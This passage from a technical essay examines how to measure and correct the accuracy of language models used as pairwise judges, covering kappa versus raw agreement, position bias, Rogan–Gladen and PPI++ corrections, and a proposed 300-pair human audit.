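On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which raw agreement doesn't subtract. With three balanced labels (A, B and tie), two raters would agree a third of the time by chance.

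The arithmetic doesn't fit. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, chance agreement of one third gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

which is far above the reported 0.511. Getting from 0.849 to 0.511 would take chance agreement of 0.69, and balanced labels can't produce that.

A more likely explanation is that raw agreement excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa includes them. Suppose people called 20% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers, and Gemini matched only one in ten of those ties. Its agreement over all pairs would be about 0.70. If Gemini called 4% of pairs ties and also split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be 0.39 and kappa would be 0.51.

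Those tie rates are guesses, but other results are consistent with them. In the 2023 study, counting ties lowered GPT-4's kappa from 0.70 to about 0.49. Krippendorff's alpha is another check because it is lower than kappa when two raters use the labels at different rates. Alpha is slightly lower than kappa for all 21 judges on MT-Bench and identical to it on RewardBench, which has no human ties. Claude Opus 4.6 barely favours either position, so its lower alpha on MT-Bench probably means that it calls ties at a different rate than people do.

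JudgeBench's figures are also hard to reconcile, although it has no human ties either. Gemini has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa. Chance agreement should be nearly the same for two judges this accurate, so the one with higher raw agreement should also have the higher kappa. Perhaps raw agreement on JudgeBench excludes pairs on which the judge named no winner. Gemini's figures would fit if it named no winner on about 5% of pairs.

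Kappa is still worth reporting, but the evaluator should calculate it on the same items as raw agreement and publish the full table of human labels against the judge's verdicts, so readers can recalculate both.

### When every correct answer comes first

The arrangement of a test set can make kappa useless. As Norman and colleagues point out, a standard way of loading RewardBench puts every correct answer in position A. The label is then always "A", so chance agreement equals the share of verdicts for A, which is also the observed agreement. For a judge that picks A on 94% of pairs,

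κ = (0.94 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94) = 0

The result is zero for any judge that picks B at least once. Raw agreement doesn't help here, because a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%.

Norman and colleagues therefore randomized the positions of the answers. When the correct answer appears equally often in each position, chance agreement is 0.50, so a judge that is right on 94% of pairs has a kappa of 0.88. Their 21 judges had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

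### Why judges change rank between test sets

Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Norman and colleagues write that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all three test sets, but Opus is fourth on RewardBench in their table.

Some of this reshuffling is noise. The judges ranked eighth to seventeenth on MT-Bench have kappas between 0.430 and 0.451. With 2,391 comparisons, each kappa has a standard error of at least about 0.015, so their order is nearly arbitrary and Minimax's low starting rank means little.

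Llama's drop is too large to be noise. It agreed with the JudgeBench labels on 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 96% for the best judges. Llama was about as good as the leading judges at predicting the human preferences recorded in the MT-Bench labels, but much worse at finding errors on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct.

MT-Bench also no longer separates strong judges well. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it hardly changed (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). A judge's rank on one public test set therefore does not reliably predict how well it will do on another task.

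### Correcting a pass rate

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still give a misleading average. If it agrees on 85% of a system's answers and wrongly passes the other 15%, it overstates the pass rate by 15 points. With another system, it might wrongly fail 15% of the answers and understate the pass rate by the same amount. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* concludes that, without further assumptions, 85% agreement guarantees the correct ranking of two systems only if their pass rates differ by more than 30 points.

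Correcting the average requires the judge's two error rates separately. **Sensitivity** is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and **specificity** is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge passes

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

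θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. Suppose a judge passes 70% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. Then

θ = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55 = 0.55

Of 1,000 answers, about 545 are correct, and the judge passes 518 of them. It also passes 182 of the 455 wrong ones, for a total of 700.

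The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Here J is 0.55, so a true difference of 10 points between two systems would appear as 5.5 points in the raw pass rates.

Both error rates have to come from a sample chosen without regard to the judge's verdicts. Suppose the evaluator instead labels 100 answers that this judge passed and 100 that it failed. About 26 of the passes and 91 of the failures will be wrong answers, so specificity appears to be 91/117, or 0.78, instead of 0.60. Weighting each labelled pass by 7 and each labelled failure by 3, to match the judge's 70% pass rate, corrects the estimate.

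### What the labelled sample adds to the uncertainty

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. With n judged answers, m₁ labelled correct answers and m₀ labelled wrong ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ specificity. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and people label a separate random sample of 200, of which 109 are correct and 91 wrong. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 0.054, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.65. The raw pass rate of 0.70 has a standard error of only 0.014, but it is a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

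Collecting more verdicts from the judge barely reduces the standard error. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.047, because more verdicts don't improve the estimates of the judge's error rates. Labelling more wrong answers than correct ones helps a little in this example. The best split, about 130 wrong answers to 70 correct ones, gives a standard error of 0.051.

This correction can be less precise than using no judge at all. If people simply marked 200 random answers and the evaluator reported the share they passed, the standard error would be 0.035. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth having. If sensitivity and specificity are both q and verdicts are unlimited, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only when θ lies within

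1/2 ± √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

At q = 0.90 this range runs from 0.17 to 0.83. Below a q of about 0.854 there is no such range.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The human labels there were users' votes, which the researchers treated as correct, so voters' errors count against the judge. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini already met the condition.

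The correction removed most of the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, it brought the average error in the estimated win rates of six chatbots close to zero. The 95% intervals, which were 18 to 27 points wide, contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method makes better use of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference measures how much the judge overstates or understates the pass rate on the labelled answers, then subtracts that amount from the judge's average on the unlabelled ones:

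θ = (judge's average on unlabelled answers) + (average of label minus verdict on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers from the same system, the judge passes 72% and people pass 54.5%. The judge overstates the pass rate by 17.5 points, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 70% − 17.5 points = 52.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ that depends on how informative it is:

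θ = (human pass rate on labelled answers) + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ here is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 0.545 − 0.54 × 0.02 = 0.534. The estimate moves down because the judge passed slightly more of the labelled answers than of the rest, so the labelled sample was probably a little easier than the rest.

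| Method, with 200 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.035 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction, 1,000 verdicts | 0.054 |
| PPI++, 1,000 verdicts | 0.030 |

The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between verdicts and labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, unless it models the individual questions. In the example ρ² is 0.36, so 200 labels are worth at most about 311.

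When a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, which gives the project's limit of a factor of two. In the project's tests on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two for every model GPT-4 judged. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model it grades could reach a factor of four.

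The Rogan–Gladen formula has a stricter requirement. With a random labelled sample and unlimited verdicts, its estimate has (1/ρ² − 1) times the variance of an estimate from the labels alone, so it is an improvement only when ρ² is above one half. By the result above, a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't meet that condition.

The Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage over simple prediction-powered inference when the labelled answers come from a different source than the answers being evaluated. Suppose 75% of the labelled answers are correct but only 54.5% of the new ones are, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The formula still gives 0.545 on average, while simple prediction-powered inference gives about 0.64. Simple prediction-powered inference therefore needs new labels from each system under evaluation.

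### Systems with different error rates

Reusing one set of error rates for several systems saves labels, but it assumes the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Suppose two systems are both correct on 55% of answers. The judge's specificity is 0.60 on the first and 0.80 on the second, perhaps because the second makes more obvious mistakes. The judge passes about 70% of the first system's answers and 61% of the second's. Correcting both with the first system's rates gives 55% and 39%, which widens the false gap from 9 points to 16.

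Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table gives estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals for some of them.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
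|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

Correcting with shared error rates moved the estimate further from the truth. The error more than doubled with Mistral Large and grew by about 60% with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference. There were signs of the problem in the labelled sample, where J for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, with an interval that included zero.

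A shared correction can give a misleading result even when the diagnostics look reassuring. On mathematics questions the two models were almost equally accurate (a difference of 0.003), and the interval for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The shared correction still gave estimates of −0.089 and −0.057, again with intervals that excluded zero, while PPI++ gave −0.009 and −0.008. Fiedler recommends PPI++ with separate labels when J is at least moderate for every system, and a weaker claim when it isn't. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimation, with an extension that lets them vary between kinds of output.

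### An audit with 1,800 calls

A complete audit of a pairwise judge can fit into 300 pairs:

1. **Write down the claim** that the verdicts are meant to support, such as "system X beats system Y", together with the rule for ties. Fix the model version, prompt and settings.
2. **Draw 300 pairs** at random from the real comparisons.
3. **Collect labels.** Two people label every pair independently, with a defined tie option, and a third settles disagreements. On 100 of the pairs, they also mark every verdict they would accept.
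4. **Run the judge** three times in each order with caching off, at the temperature it will have in use. This takes 300 × 2 × 3 = 1,800 calls.
5. **Analyse by pair.** The six verdicts on a pair count as one observation, and disagreement between identical runs is the baseline for the swap test.
6. **Estimate the win rate** with PPI++ if the judge will also grade unlabelled pairs. Use the same number of calls per pair in both sets, since an average of six verdicts makes different errors from an average of two.

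At three minutes a pair, the first two labels take 30 hours of human work, probably the largest cost.

| Publish | Stop using the judge, or weaken the claim, if |
|---|---|
| Share of unreadable replies | It exceeds 1% |
| Disagreement between identical runs | A rerun could change the winner |
| Counts for all nine swap outcomes, flip rate and net position bias | X wins in one order and Y in the other |
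| Agreement and kappa, between people and between judge and people | The judge's kappa is clearly below the people's |
| Sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals | An interval for J includes zero, or J clearly differs between systems |
| Raw and corrected win rates, with intervals | The corrected interval includes 50% |

Most of these limits are rules of thumb. A sensitivity of 0.95 may be too low for a safety test but higher than necessary for choosing between two chatbots. If J differs between systems, the judge may still be usable with separate labels for each. If only the last sign appears, the judge may be fine, but the evidence doesn't favour either system.

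For a pairwise judge, sensitivity is the share of pairs labeled by humans as wins for X that the judge also gives to X, and specificity is the share labeled as wins for Y that it also gives to Y. If several systems are compared with one baseline, the evaluator calculates both rates for each system. Three hundred pairs are too few for precise estimates. With 100 pairs per system and both rates at 0.80, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.60, with a margin of 0.16, and a difference in J between two systems has a margin of about 0.22. The audit will therefore detect a collapse like the one in biology but miss smaller differences. A win rate based on the 300 labels alone has a margin of nearly 6 points, which PPI++ might reduce to between 4 and 5.

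The write-up should also name the correction method and state whether systems share labels. Fiedler asks authors to state which sources of randomness an interval covers, such as the choice of items, the labelled sample or repeated runs. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds the more basic question of whether the judge was grading other models' output or labelling text from another source.

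Norman and colleagues propose a shorter, five-step protocol: report kappa next to raw agreement, swap positions, run the judge at least three times, use at least two test sets, and check net position bias when repeatability is high. It uses existing labels, so it takes far less human work. But it reports net bias without a flip rate, and it doesn't measure human agreement or correct for the judge's errors.

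Their fourth step asks for one test set based on preferences and one based on correctness. The 300 pairs can't cover both, because an evaluator's own labels usually record only one of these. On MT-Bench alone, Llama 3.3 70B would have looked like one of the best judges available. If the judge also has to recognise correct answers, running the 350 JudgeBench pairs in both orders adds 700 calls and no labelling.
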